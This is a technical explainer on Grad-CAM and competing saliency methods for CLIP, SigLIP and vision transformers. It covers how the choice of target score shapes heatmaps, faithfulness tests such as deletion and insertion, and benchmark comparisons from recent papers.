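*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves this for ordinary class scores and illustrates it with a picture of a cat and a boxer dog. On a ResNet-18, the map for the "tiger cat" score before the softmax also highlights the dog. The map for the probability after the softmax doesn't, because it subtracts the map for the "boxer" score.

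A probability map therefore depends on the label list. Replacing "landbird" with "boat" changes what the formula subtracts, even if the picture, the model and the text for "waterbird" stay the same.

The gradient also shrinks as the model becomes more certain. With two labels, its size is proportional to $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.0001 at 0.9999. Rescaling the map hides the shrinkage. In Cai's extreme case, a ResNet-18 gives "axolotl" a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and the probability map does not highlight the animal.

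Lerma and Lucas suggest using the logarithm of the class probability $p_c$ instead of the probability itself, but found that it rarely made a noticeable difference. This is expected for Grad-CAM, because taking the logarithm divides the whole gradient by $p_c$, and rescaling the map removes that factor. Cai adds the class score to the log-probability, which keeps the gradient from vanishing but brings back the features that all labels share. Another option is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, whose gradient has the same direction as the probability's and doesn't vanish merely because $p_c$ nears 1.

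### The difference between two labels

For two labels $a$ and $b$, the gradient of the difference in cosines is

$$\nabla_f (r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{|f|}\Big(t_a - t_b - (r_a - r_b)\frac{f}{|f|}\Big).$$

Anything the two text vectors share cancels in $t_a - t_b$. If these are the only two labels, the log-odds are exactly $s(r_a - r_b)$, so the difference and the probability give the same map after rescaling. The difference is the better choice numerically because it doesn't flatten out as the probability does near 0 and 1. Wang and Wang (2022) make the general case for the difference in *Why Not Other Classes?*, arguing that neither class score alone explains a two-class softmax decision because only the difference between the scores affects the outcome.

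### A waterbird, a landbird and a peak that moves

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that embeddings have four entries, for bird, water, land and sky, and that a picture has three patches whose vectors add up to the image embedding:

- bird patch: (3, 0, 0, 0)
- water patch: (0, 2, 0, 0)
- sky patch: (0, 0, 0, 6)

The image embedding is then $f = (3, 2, 0, 6)$, which has length 7. Let the text vectors be (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) for "a photo of a waterbird" and (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) for "a photo of a landbird". The cosines are $(2.4+1.2)/7 = 0.514$ and $2.4/7 = 0.343$. The gap between them is much wider than in the earlier CLIP example, so the scale here is 10 instead of 100, which gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.85.

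The patch vectors are summed, so every patch has the same gradient. A patch's value on the map is the dot product of its vector with that gradient. The gradient of the "waterbird" cosine is (0.083, 0.065, 0, −0.063), so the bird patch gets 3 × 0.083, or about 0.248.

| Target score | Bird | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with "waterbird" | 0.248 | 0.129 | −0.378 |
| Cosine with "landbird" | 0.280 | −0.028 | −0.252 |
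| "Waterbird" cosine minus "landbird" cosine | −0.031 | 0.157 | −0.126 |
| Probability of "waterbird" | −0.041 | 0.204 | −0.163 |

When the target is the cosine, the "waterbird" map is brightest on the bird and about half as bright on the water. If the target is instead the difference or the probability, the ReLU removes everything except the water.

Each map is accurate for its own target. Removing the bird patch lowers the "waterbird" cosine from 0.514 to 0.190 but slightly raises the probability of "waterbird", from 0.85 to 0.87. Removing the water patch makes the cosines for the two labels equal, so the probability drops to 0.5. The bird makes the image match the text, but the choice between the two labels depends on the water. The cosine map would therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether this classifier's decision relies on the background.

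At CLIP's usual scale of 100, the probability of "landbird" in this example would be about 0.00000004, and the peak of the probability map would be about 0.0000006 before rescaling. 32-bit floating-point numbers are barely precise enough to separate 1 minus this probability from 1, so rounding can distort the map's pattern as well as its magnitude.

Each row of the table adds up to zero, apart from rounding, because the gradient of a cosine is always perpendicular to $f$, and here $f$ is the sum of the patches. Any positive value on one patch must therefore be offset by negative values elsewhere, which the ReLU sets to zero. A real encoder doesn't just add up its patches, so the values don't cancel exactly. Still, Chen, Li and colleagues found in *gScoreCAM* that about 47% of Grad-CAM's channel weights were negative on one of CLIP's ResNet encoders, and that the average map over 4,000 samples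 was negative everywhere before the ReLU.

### What the choice of target does in real networks

In an example from Wang and Wang, a classifier gave a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for both labels highlighted the bird. Blurring the pixels with negative values on the albatross map should have raised the albatross probability, but lowered it to below 0.05. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a map computed from the probability, the albatross probability rose to 0.835.

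*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the main experiments on a VGG-16 trained to tell 200 bird species apart, using pictures where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two species, the table shows the average probability relative to the other when only the regions with positive values on that species' map stayed sharp.

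| Species | Original picture | Map from the class score | Map from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The probability maps for the top two species were almost complementary, as expected from the formula when two labels have nearly all the probability. In one picture, the map for the top species concentrated on a few spots of background, which suggested the model might be using them. When one species dominated, the two kinds of map looked the same.

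Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that these results are less impressive than they look, because the test measures probability, and a map built from the gradient of the probability should do well on it. The experiment does show that the choice of target matters when two labels are close, which is also when the background is most likely to change the decision.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) deliberately exploits the same gap between class scores and probabilities. Adding the same term to all of a network's class scores leaves every probability unchanged, but the term can vary with the image and so have its own gradient. In the demonstration, adding such a term strongly distorted the Grad-CAM maps computed from class scores but did not change those computed from probabilities.

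CLIP's training only partly limits such shared shifts. A term that raises all of an image's cosines equally cancels out when the loss compares texts for that image, but not when it compares images for one text.

Papers don't always specify the target score they used. Yang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPin*, use text-conditioned Grad-CAM maps to compare three ways of training CLIP and report that their own method suppresses irrelevant background. The main text doesn't name the target score, so a reader can't tell whether the maps show everything that matches the input text or only what distinguishes that text from other labels.

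### Labels for things that are not in the picture

CLIP can compute the cosine similarity between any picture and any text, so Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for "camel" from a photograph of a duck. The map shows which regions make the picture more similar to the text, even if the overall similarity is very low. Rescaling sets the map's brightest cell to 1, as it does on the map for "duck".

When the target is a label's probability, the heatmap for an absent label can highlight the background simply because of how the map is calculated. If another label has nearly all the probability, the absent label's map is approximately its own cosine map minus the other label's. Regions that support the other label become darker, and the rest become relatively brighter. In the invented example, the map for the probability of "landbird" is the "waterbird" map with its signs reversed. It peaks on the sky,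 although the "landbird" text vector has no sky component, because more sky lowers both cosines and narrows the gap between them, which raises the probability of "landbird".

CLIP can also give a label a low probability when its object is clearly visible. Chen and colleagues discuss a picture of an apple with a paper sign reading "iPod" stuck to it. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7% and "Granny Smith" 0.1%, but separate maps for the two labels, made with a relative of Grad-CAM, correctly highlighted the sign and the apple. The maps show that the image's similarity score for "Granny Smith" still depended on the apple. They don't explain why "iPod" scored higher, which would require a map of the difference between the two scores.

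### CLIP-ES and background labels

*CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents CLIP-ES, a method for outlining objects that deliberately uses the dependence on the label list. CLIP-ES takes a picture and the names of the objects in it, and produces a mask for each object. When the researchers used class scores as targets, the map for "boat" spread onto the water and the map for "train" onto the railway. They suspect this happens because CLIP was trained on captions, which often mention several things at once, so the labels don't compete.

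To solve this, they took the gradient of the softmax probability and added 25 background labels, including "water", "sea", "lake", "grass", "sky" and "railway". The map for "boat" is then weaker in regions that strongly support "water". On PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, they measured the overlap between the maps and the true object masks as the shared area divided by the combined area.

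| Target score | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Class score, without softmax | 49.4% |
| Softmax over the 20 object labels | 53.3% |
| Softmax with 25 background labels added | 58.6% |

The overlap rose by 22.8 percentage points for boats and 13.7 for trains.

This is good for segmentation, but it makes the maps unsuitable for measuring background reliance. In the invented example, suppose the user adds a third label, "water", with the text vector (0, 1, 0, 0). The probability of "waterbird" falls only from 0.85 to 0.78, but the "waterbird" map now has 0.152 on the bird and 0.090 on the water. The peak has moved back to the bird, although the image embedding and its similarity to "waterbird" and "landbird" are unchanged. For the same reason, a clean CLIP-ES map of a boat is not evidence that CLIP can recognise boats without water.

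CLIP-ES also changes the model's output by replacing the class token with the average of the patch tokens before comparing the image with the text. This raised the overlap from 43.8% to 58.6%. The better maps therefore explain a score that CLIP doesn't normally compute. A study of an existing classifier should keep that classifier's own output and list of labels.

### Prompt wording and prompt averaging

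Since the text vector sets the direction of the gradient, changing the label's wording can move the heatmap. Lin and colleagues noticed that maps for "person" concentrated on faces, perhaps because CLIP treats people and clothes as separate concepts. Replacing the label with "person with clothes, people, human" raised the overlap with the true masks from 43.6% to 51.6%. For birds, adding synonyms raised the overlap less, from 62.9% to 63.9%.

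Many users of CLIP write each label in several templates and average the text vectors, which usually improves classification. When the Grad-CAM target is the cosine between the image vector and the averaged text vector, it equals the sum of the separate cosines divided by a constant. Before the ReLU, the map is therefore proportional to the average of the maps for the separate templates, which reduces the influence of quirks in any single phrasing.

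When the target is a probability, averaging over prompt templates also changes how strongly the labels compete. Lin and colleagues found that averaging improved classification on ImageNet but wasn't the best choice for their masks. They argue that it makes the top label more dominant, which suppresses the other objects in a picture that contains several. To test this, they measured how unevenly each of 20 templates spread the softmax scores over the labels present. Templates with more even scores tended to give better masks. The best was "a clean origami {}.", which they adopted although the pictures were not of origami.

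Twenty templates on one dataset are modest evidence for the explanation, but they show that wording that produces good masks can be odd for classification. Choosing a prompt because its map covers the object biases any later test of background reliance, as does choosing a layer for that reason. The heatmap should use the same prompt as the classifier, including any averaging over templates.

### CLIP's ResNet encoders and SigLIP

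Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as the image encoder. The largest one that Chen and colleagues tested ends in a 12 by 12 grid with 3,072 channels. An ordinary ResNet averages its final grid, but CLIP's version combines the cells in an attention step that uses their average as the query. Chen and colleagues note that the original class activation mapping therefore cannot be used with this design.

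Grad-CAM can use the last convolutional grid directly, because there is no class token to remove and every cell can affect the score. But the attention step gives the cells different weights, so averaging the gradient over the grid loses information, as it does in a vision transformer. Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 CLIP highlighted the object named in the text, but with more noise in the background than their own method.

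SigLIP, a Google model that also has separate image and text encoders, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, a function that turns a single number into a probability. It scores each image-text pair separately as $q = \sigma(s\,r + b)$, where $b$ is a learned constant. The gradient is

$$\nabla_f q = s\,q(1-q)\,\nabla_f r,$$

which is a positive multiple of the gradient of the cosine. After rescaling, a map for SigLIP's probability is therefore the same as a map for its cosine, and adding or removing other labels has no effect. The gradient still shrinks when $q$ is close to 0 or 1. To find out why SigLIP scores "waterbird" above "landbird", one needs the difference between the two similarities, as with CLIP.

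SigLIP's image encoder has no class token. A pooling head with a learned query combines the patch tokens after the last block, so the output of that block has a non-zero gradient and can serve as the target layer. Code written for CLIP that drops the first token would remove an image patch if applied to SigLIP.

### One map per word in models with cross-attention

CLIP compresses the whole text into one vector before comparing it with the image, so "a dog is playing with a frisbee" gets a single heatmap. To see the dog and the frisbee separately, the user has to run a shorter text for each. Chen and colleagues explain that CLIP encodes images and text separately so that a search engine can store their vectors in advance, whereas a model that mixes the two has to process each pair together.

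ALBEF and BLIP are models that do mix them. They have additional layers with cross-attention, in which each word token has a query and the image patches supply the keys and values. Each word therefore has its own row of attention weights over the patches. The usual target is a matching score, which estimates whether the text describes the image. If $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to patch $j$ in head $h$, and $y$ is the matching score, a common version of Grad-CAM for $H$ heads is

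$$L_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h A^h_{ij}\,\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ij}}\Big).$$

The map for word $i$ consists of that word's values for all patches, arranged on the grid. Wall and colleagues consider the attention weights the clearest source for such maps, because the outputs of a cross-attention step correspond to words and no longer have positions in the image.

Per-word maps can show which part of a text the background supports. If the model splits "waterbird" into "water" and "bird", the lake may be bright in the map for "water" and dark in the map for "bird". The separation is imperfect because self-attention has already mixed the words' content. A matching score also doesn't compare the text with other labels, so a word's map can include features that would fit "landbird" equally well.

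## How faithful Grad-CAM is on transformers, and what rival methods do instead

A heatmap is faithful if the regions it scores highly are the ones that most affect the model's output. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee this even with the right target score, because it averages gradients over the image and uses a linear approximation of the model. To measure faithfulness, researchers usually remove parts of the image and record how the output changes.

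### Deletion, insertion and localisation

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image and a label, and rank the pixels from highest to lowest.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, usually by setting them to a fixed colour such as black, and run the model again.
3. Record the probability of the label or, over many images, the share that the model still classifies correctly.
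4. Remove the next batch of pixels and repeat, then average the recorded values.

A low average is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high average is good.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a bird on a lake a "waterbird" probability of 0.9. Removing the bird lowers the probability to 0.8, removing the water lowers it to 0.3, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. The sky has no effect. Two heatmaps that rank these regions differently would score as follows.

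| Order of regions on the heatmap | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, water, sky | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Water, bird, sky | 0.23 | 0.87 |

The map that peaks on the water is more faithful, because this model relies mainly on the water. A localisation test, which measures how well a map covers the labelled object, would give a higher score to the map that peaks on the bird. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that good localisation doesn't imply faithfulness.

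A map can localise objects well without depending on the model. Most photographs in ImageNet-v2, a re-collected version of ImageNet, have one object near the centre. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 52.5% on that dataset for a map with the same bright spot in the middle of every picture. Grad-CAM on one of CLIP's ResNet encoders scored 38.9%.

### The model-randomisation check

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the heatmap each time. If the map barely changes, it can't reflect what the network has learned, and may only be tracing edges in the picture. In their experiments on convolutional networks, Grad-CAM passed but guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines of objects,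 failed.

Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. A map that changes with the model's weights can still rank image regions wrongly, and the check doesn't measure how large the error is.

Heatmaps should also change with the image, but some don't. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained networks to sort semiconductor wafers into nine classes, eight for defect patterns and one for wafers without defects. On a ResNet-18 with added attention modules, Grad-CAM put nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for every class. The rank correlation between the heatmaps and the defects' positions averaged 0.037, although the network's balanced accuracy was 90%.

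### Rivals that read the attention step

Most methods designed for transformers start from the step in which the class token collects information from the patches. As before, one attention head of the last block gives the class token $o=\sum_j a_j v_j$, the sum of the patches' values weighted by attention, and $g$ is the gradient of the target score with respect to $o$. Patch $j$ then contributes $a_j\,(g\cdot v_j)$ to a linear approximation of the score. Several rival methods differ mainly in which parts of this product they keep.

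Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, keeps only the attention weights. It averages them over heads in each layer and combines the layers by matrix multiplication:

$$R_\ell = \tfrac12\,(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the table of attention weights between all tokens in layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The class token's row of the final table becomes the heatmap. The calculation doesn't use a label, so the maps for "waterbird" and "landbird" are identical.

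Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two methods in 2021 that do depend on the label. The first combines attention gradients with relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and splits it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. The second, GAME (Generic Attention-Model Explainability), is simpler. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, averages over heads to get a table $\bar A_\ell$, and combines the layers with the update $R \leftarrow R + \bar A_\ell R$. The gradient of the score with respect to $a_j$ is $g\cdot v_j$, so in the last block GAME uses the positive part of $a_j\,(g\cdot v_j)$.

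LeGrad, by Bousselham and colleagues (2025), sums the gradients with respect to the attention weights across layers, without multiplying them by the weights themselves. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, credit this approach with filtering out artefacts from a few unusual tokens. But without the multiplication, a patch can score highly even if the class token doesn't attend to it, because the gradient measures the effect that more attention would have.

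BiCAM, from *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026), keeps the whole product $a_j\,(g\cdot v_j)$, including its sign. It sums this product over heads and over the last eight of twelve blocks, after making the attention weights $a_j$ somewhat more even. It applies no ReLU, so patches that lower the score remain visible as negative values.

### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP for CLIP. It produces a heatmap for the similarity $S$ between an image and a text, in four steps.

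1. **Split the score by layer.** Because of the residual connections, the final class token is a sum of the layers' contributions. If everything after the attention steps were linear, $S$ would split into one part per layer. For images, Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer.
2. **Compute channel weights.** The weight of channel $c$ is $w_c = \partial S/\partial o_c$, the gradient with respect to entry $c$ of the attention output for the class token. There is only one such vector per image, so no averaging over patches takes place.
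3. **Use the attention values as the feature map.** Substituting $o=\sum_i a_i v_i$ gives $S \approx \sum_i \sum_c w_c\,a_i\,v_{ic}$, in which each patch $i$ has its own share.
4. **Loosen the spatial weights.** CLIP's attention weights are so concentrated on a few patches that the map would look like a map of raw attention. Grad-ECLIP replaces $a_i$ with $\lambda_i$, the dot product of the class token's query and the patch's key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the image.

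The heatmap is then

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big).$$

Unlike Grad-CAM, this method weights the content that the class token draws on. Loosening makes it less exact, because the softmax may give a patch almost no attention while $\lambda_i$ is 0.5. The map can then highlight a patch that the class token barely used. Zhao and colleagues argue that the softmax hides important information in such patches. The linear step is also an approximation, since a two-layer network and normalisation follow the attention step.

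To draw the maps, Zhao and colleagues also run CLIP's attention with one head instead of the usual twelve, and this change matters more for studying backgrounds. With all twelve, the maps also highlight some of the object's surroundings. They infer that separate heads help the model encode context, and they prefer one head because the map then concentrates on the named object. But people use CLIP with twelve heads, so the single-head maps may miss some of its use of the background.

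The table applies the formulas to one head of the last block, using invented numbers. The attention weights are 0.6 for a bird patch, 0.3 for water and 0.1 for sky, and the corresponding values of $g\cdot v_j$ are 0.5, 2 and −3. The attention weights give $\lambda_j$ values of 1, 0.61 and 0. For BiCAM, the table omits the step that evens out attention.

| Method | Value for patch $j$ | Bird | Water | Sky |
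|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | $a_j$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| LeGrad | $\max(0,\;g\cdot v_j)$ | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| GAME | $\max(0,\;a_j\,g\cdot v_j)$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Grad-ECLIP | $\max(0,\;\lambda_j\,g\cdot v_j)$ | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0 |
| BiCAM | $a_j\,g\cdot v_j$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Rollout peaks on the bird, although the water adds twice as much to the score. Only BiCAM shows that the sky lowers the score.

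### gScoreCAM

gScoreCAM, from Chen and colleagues, keeps Grad-CAM's feature maps but weights them by experiment:

1. Run CLIP forwards and backwards once, and keep the 300 channels with the highest average gradient.
2. Enlarge each of these channels to the size of the image and multiply the image by it, so that only the regions where the channel is active stay visible.
3. Run CLIP on each of the 300 masked images and record its similarity to the text.
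4. Turn the similarities into positive weights with a softmax, and add up the channels under those weights.

An older method, ScoreCAM, does this for all 3,072 channels of the ResNet encoder and took about 56 seconds per image, compared with 7.4 for gScoreCAM and 0.2 for Grad-CAM. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with many objects, a box drawn around the gScoreCAM map matched the object's true box in 20.8% of cases, compared with 11.6% for Grad-CAM. Choosing the 300 channels at random still gave 18.6%, so most of the gain seems to come from the measured similarities rather than the gradients.

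These tests measure only localisation, mostly on ResNets. On COCO with CLIP's ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM scored 12.7% and GAME scored 12.8%. gScoreCAM also can't subtract a channel that lowers the similarity, because all its weights are positive.

### Results on CLIP ViT-B/16

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with seven others on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Two of the seven compare image patches directly with the text. MaskCLIP passes each patch's value from the last attention step through the remaining linear layers and takes the cosine similarity with the text embedding. CLIP Surgery changes CLIP's architecture before making the comparison. Neither uses gradients, so a patch that resembles the text can be bright in the heatmap even if the class token did not use it.

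Grad-CAM's target was the cosine similarity with the true label, and its target layer was the output of block eleven, which is close to the standard recipe. The researchers removed or restored 0.5% of the pixels in each of 100 steps and recorded top-1 accuracy over 1,000 labels. The last column of the table gives the share of 12,419 images with object outlines in which the map's highest point lay on the object.

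| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Peak on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 13.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18.5% |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 47.1% |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 40.4% |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 57.6% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89.0% |

Grad-ECLIP has the best deletion score and is level with CLIP Surgery on insertion. CLIP Surgery does worse on deletion because its maps are almost equally bright all over the object, so the first pixels removed aren't the most important. Without its spatial weights, Grad-ECLIP scores 0.254 on deletion and 0.372 on insertion, so most of its advantage over Grad-CAM must come from the channel weights and the attention values.

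The target score doesn't explain Grad-CAM's poor results. That score, the cosine with one label, doesn't quite match a test of accuracy, which depends on how the labels compare, but the other text-specific methods had the same mismatch. Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP also ranked in the same order when the maps were for CLIP's predicted label, and when the task was to match COCO images with captions. On the COCO task, Grad-CAM had the lowest insertion score of all eight methods.

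Grad-CAM scores higher on deletion than on insertion, but a random map probably would too, so the gap doesn't show that Grad-CAM is worse than random. Both tests stop at half the image, which leaves at least half the pixels visible throughout the deletion test and at most half throughout the insertion test. The comparison has no random baseline, so it ranks the methods without showing how far any of them is from chance.

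In the images with outlines, Grad-CAM's peak lay off the object more than four-fifths of the time, while Grad-ECLIP's did so only 11% of the time for the same model. Removing the pixels that Grad-ECLIP ranks highest also harms the model's predictions more than removing Grad-CAM's, so many of Grad-CAM's background peaks are probably errors of the method rather than signs of background reliance. Grad-ECLIP's use of a single head may exaggerate the difference between the methods, but the difference is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

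Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would match more strongly to an image. Their accuracy was 67.6% without heatmaps and 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP heatmaps. Everyone answered the questions without heatmaps first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

### The 2026 benchmarks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on eight trained networks: a ResNet-50, an ordinary ViT-B/16 and six newer designs, including Swin. All the networks processed the same 1,000 ImageNet images, and Grad-CAM on the ViT used the standard layer.

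On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the object's bounding box in 93% of images, the best result of the 13 methods. The boxes are large, though, so a random point falls inside one about 60% of the time. When exact outlines replaced the boxes, 56% of Grad-CAM's heat lay on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. No method in the outline test exceeded 60% on any network.

The ranking of methods depended heavily on the network. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM did worst on EfficientViT, which replaces the softmax in attention with a cheaper linear operation. On the larger of two EfficientViT versions, the peak of Grad-CAM's heatmap fell inside the box only 55% of the time, slightly less often than a random point would.

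Small implementation details also affected the scores. The benchmark measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so a lower score means a more stable map. Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 with pytorch-grad-cam, but 0.27 when the researchers checked 100 images with their own minimal version. They attribute the gap to differences in software and target layer.

The following month, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a form of relevance propagation for newer transformers and compared it with 14 existing methods on ten architectures. HiLRP sorts a network's operations into four types, each with a rule for passing relevance backwards without creating or losing any. In attention steps, it treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the values. The rules conserve relevance exactly between tokens but not down to the pixels,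 where the map's total ranged from 13% to 77% of the class score on five networks.

The HiLRP benchmark isn't independent evidence about Grad-CAM. It has the same lead author as the August study, and Grad-CAM's bounding-box scores are identical in both papers on all eight shared networks, although the papers describe different sample sizes. The benchmark does add a comparison with Shapley values, which are estimated by adding an image's segments back in many random orders and averaging how much each segment changes the score. The table gives the rank correlation between the heatmaps and the Shapley values for 50 images.

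| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |

Each figure has a margin of about 0.06, so HiLRP is clearly better than Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT. On Swin and PVT-v2, another transformer that shrinks its grid in stages, Grad-CAM matches the Shapley values much better than integrated gradients does, a method that adds up pixel gradients between a blank image and the real one. The table doesn't include an ordinary ViT.

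The HiLRP paper also shows that a localisation score can be a poor test of whether a heatmap explains the prediction. Applying an older relevance method to PVT-v2 without suitable rules gave maps whose relevance summed to zero. These maps did not account for the prediction at all, but their peaks still fell on the object 80% of the time.

DAVE treats the attention weights, normalisation and activations as fixed for a given image, which removes the effect that patches have through their keys. It then averages the result over 50 copies of the image with slight rotations and added noise. On a ViT-B/16, DAVE placed 78.6% of its heat inside the object's box, compared with 80.1% for LeGrad and 80.8% for Chefer and colleagues' first method. On DeiT-B, DAVE came first with 82.2%. Wróbel and colleagues didn't include Grad-CAM in the comparison.

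DAVE's averaging suppresses patterns that stay in place when the image moves, such as the outline of the patch grid. Wróbel and colleagues accept that these patterns contribute to the model's behaviour but consider them uninformative about individual predictions. Suppressing them produces cleaner maps, but a map is less faithful to the extent that it leaves out something the model uses.

Su and Luo tested BiCAM on a ViT-B/16 by removing patches in two orders, most important first and least important first. The score is the area under the least-important-first curve minus the area under the most-important-first curve. BiCAM scored 0.382 on ImageNet, ahead of 0.369 for the attention-based method of Leem and Seo and 0.269 for attention rollout. The comparison again left out plain Grad-CAM.

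In BiCAM, some settings that improved faithfulness made localisation worse. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, evening out the attention weights further raised the faithfulness score from 0.463 to 0.490 but cut the overlap with the objects from 0.370 to 0.206. Using all twelve blocks had the same two effects on a smaller scale. Su and Luo chose the settings with the best overlap, but faithfulness is the better criterion for someone looking for background reliance.

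### Objections to the tests, and replies

The most common objection to deletion tests is that they feed the model unnatural images. A photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because of the patches themselves and not because of what they cover. Poolpol and colleagues tested for this effect on their breast MRI classifier by removing patches in four ways. The table gives the average confidence during deletion, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is a version of rollout that also uses gradients.

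| Replacement for a removed patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| None (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When patches are removed by blacking them out, Grad-CAM's ranking is hardly better than a random order, because black patches ruin the prediction wherever they are. Attention masking blocks the other tokens from attending to the removed patches, so the model gets no artificial pixels. With masking, the gap between Grad-CAM and a random order grows from 0.008 to 0.176. Masking answers the objection well for transformers, though a model trained on complete images may still behave oddly when patches are missing.

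Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and retraining the network, so that images with holes are no longer outside its training data. In this test, several methods did about as well as random rankings. But the retrained network is a different model and may rely on other cues. Later work tried to fill the holes with more realistic pixels, but the result then depends on how good the filling is.

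Changing what replaces the removed pixels can even reverse a ranking. In the wafer study, when Jia and colleagues set pixels to zero, a small ViT with attention rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, while three other networks with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order of the networks reversed. They conclude that faithfulness is a property of the combination of model, heatmap method and way of removing pixels.

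RISE builds its map from the model's output on thousands of randomly masked images. It scored about 0.1 on all four networks in the zeroing test, by far the best result, but the test may favour RISE because RISE also masks images by setting pixels to zero.

Faithfulness metrics can also disagree because deletion tests whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the output, while insertion tests whether they are sufficient. If the bird and the lake are each enough for "waterbird", removing either one changes little, but restoring either one brings the label back. This disagreement is informative, and a study that reports only one score would miss it.

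Some metrics, such as faithfulness correlation, may measure almost nothing. Faithfulness correlation changes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the network's output with the heatmap values at those pixels. In the August benchmark, the averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no difference between methods. The HiLRP paper attributes this to the robustness of modern transformers, whose output barely changes when small areas are masked.

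The settings could explain this more simply. Each correlation came from only 20 trials, each of which changed 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image. Correlations computed from 20 unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.23 by chance, and the spread between images was similar, at 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, and larger masks and more trials might still separate the methods.

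### Where Grad-CAM stands across models and metrics

Grad-CAM's rank depends more on the model than on the metric.

| Model | Test | Grad-CAM's rank |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Deletion | 5th of 8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Insertion | 7th of 8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Peak on the object | 6th of 8 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels | Peak in the object's box | 1st of 13 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels | Heat inside the outline | 1st of 6 |
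| Breast MRI transformer | Deletion with attention masking | Joint 1st of 6 |
| Breast MRI transformer | Insertion with attention masking | 1st of 6 |

The best-supported conclusion is that Grad-CAM is less faithful than Grad-ECLIP on CLIP. Grad-ECLIP scores better on deletion and insertion, on ImageNet and COCO, and for true and predicted labels. The main weakness is that all this evidence comes from Grad-ECLIP's designers, who tried Grad-CAM at only one layer. It is less clear whether Grad-CAM is better than attention rollout on CLIP, since it scores better on deletion but worse on insertion.

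Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT whether it is judged by localisation or by Shapley values. For ordinary vision transformers, the evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful is weaker than its first-place rankings suggest, because the ImageNet results concern localisation, and the good deletion and insertion scores come from a single MRI model that was not very accurate.

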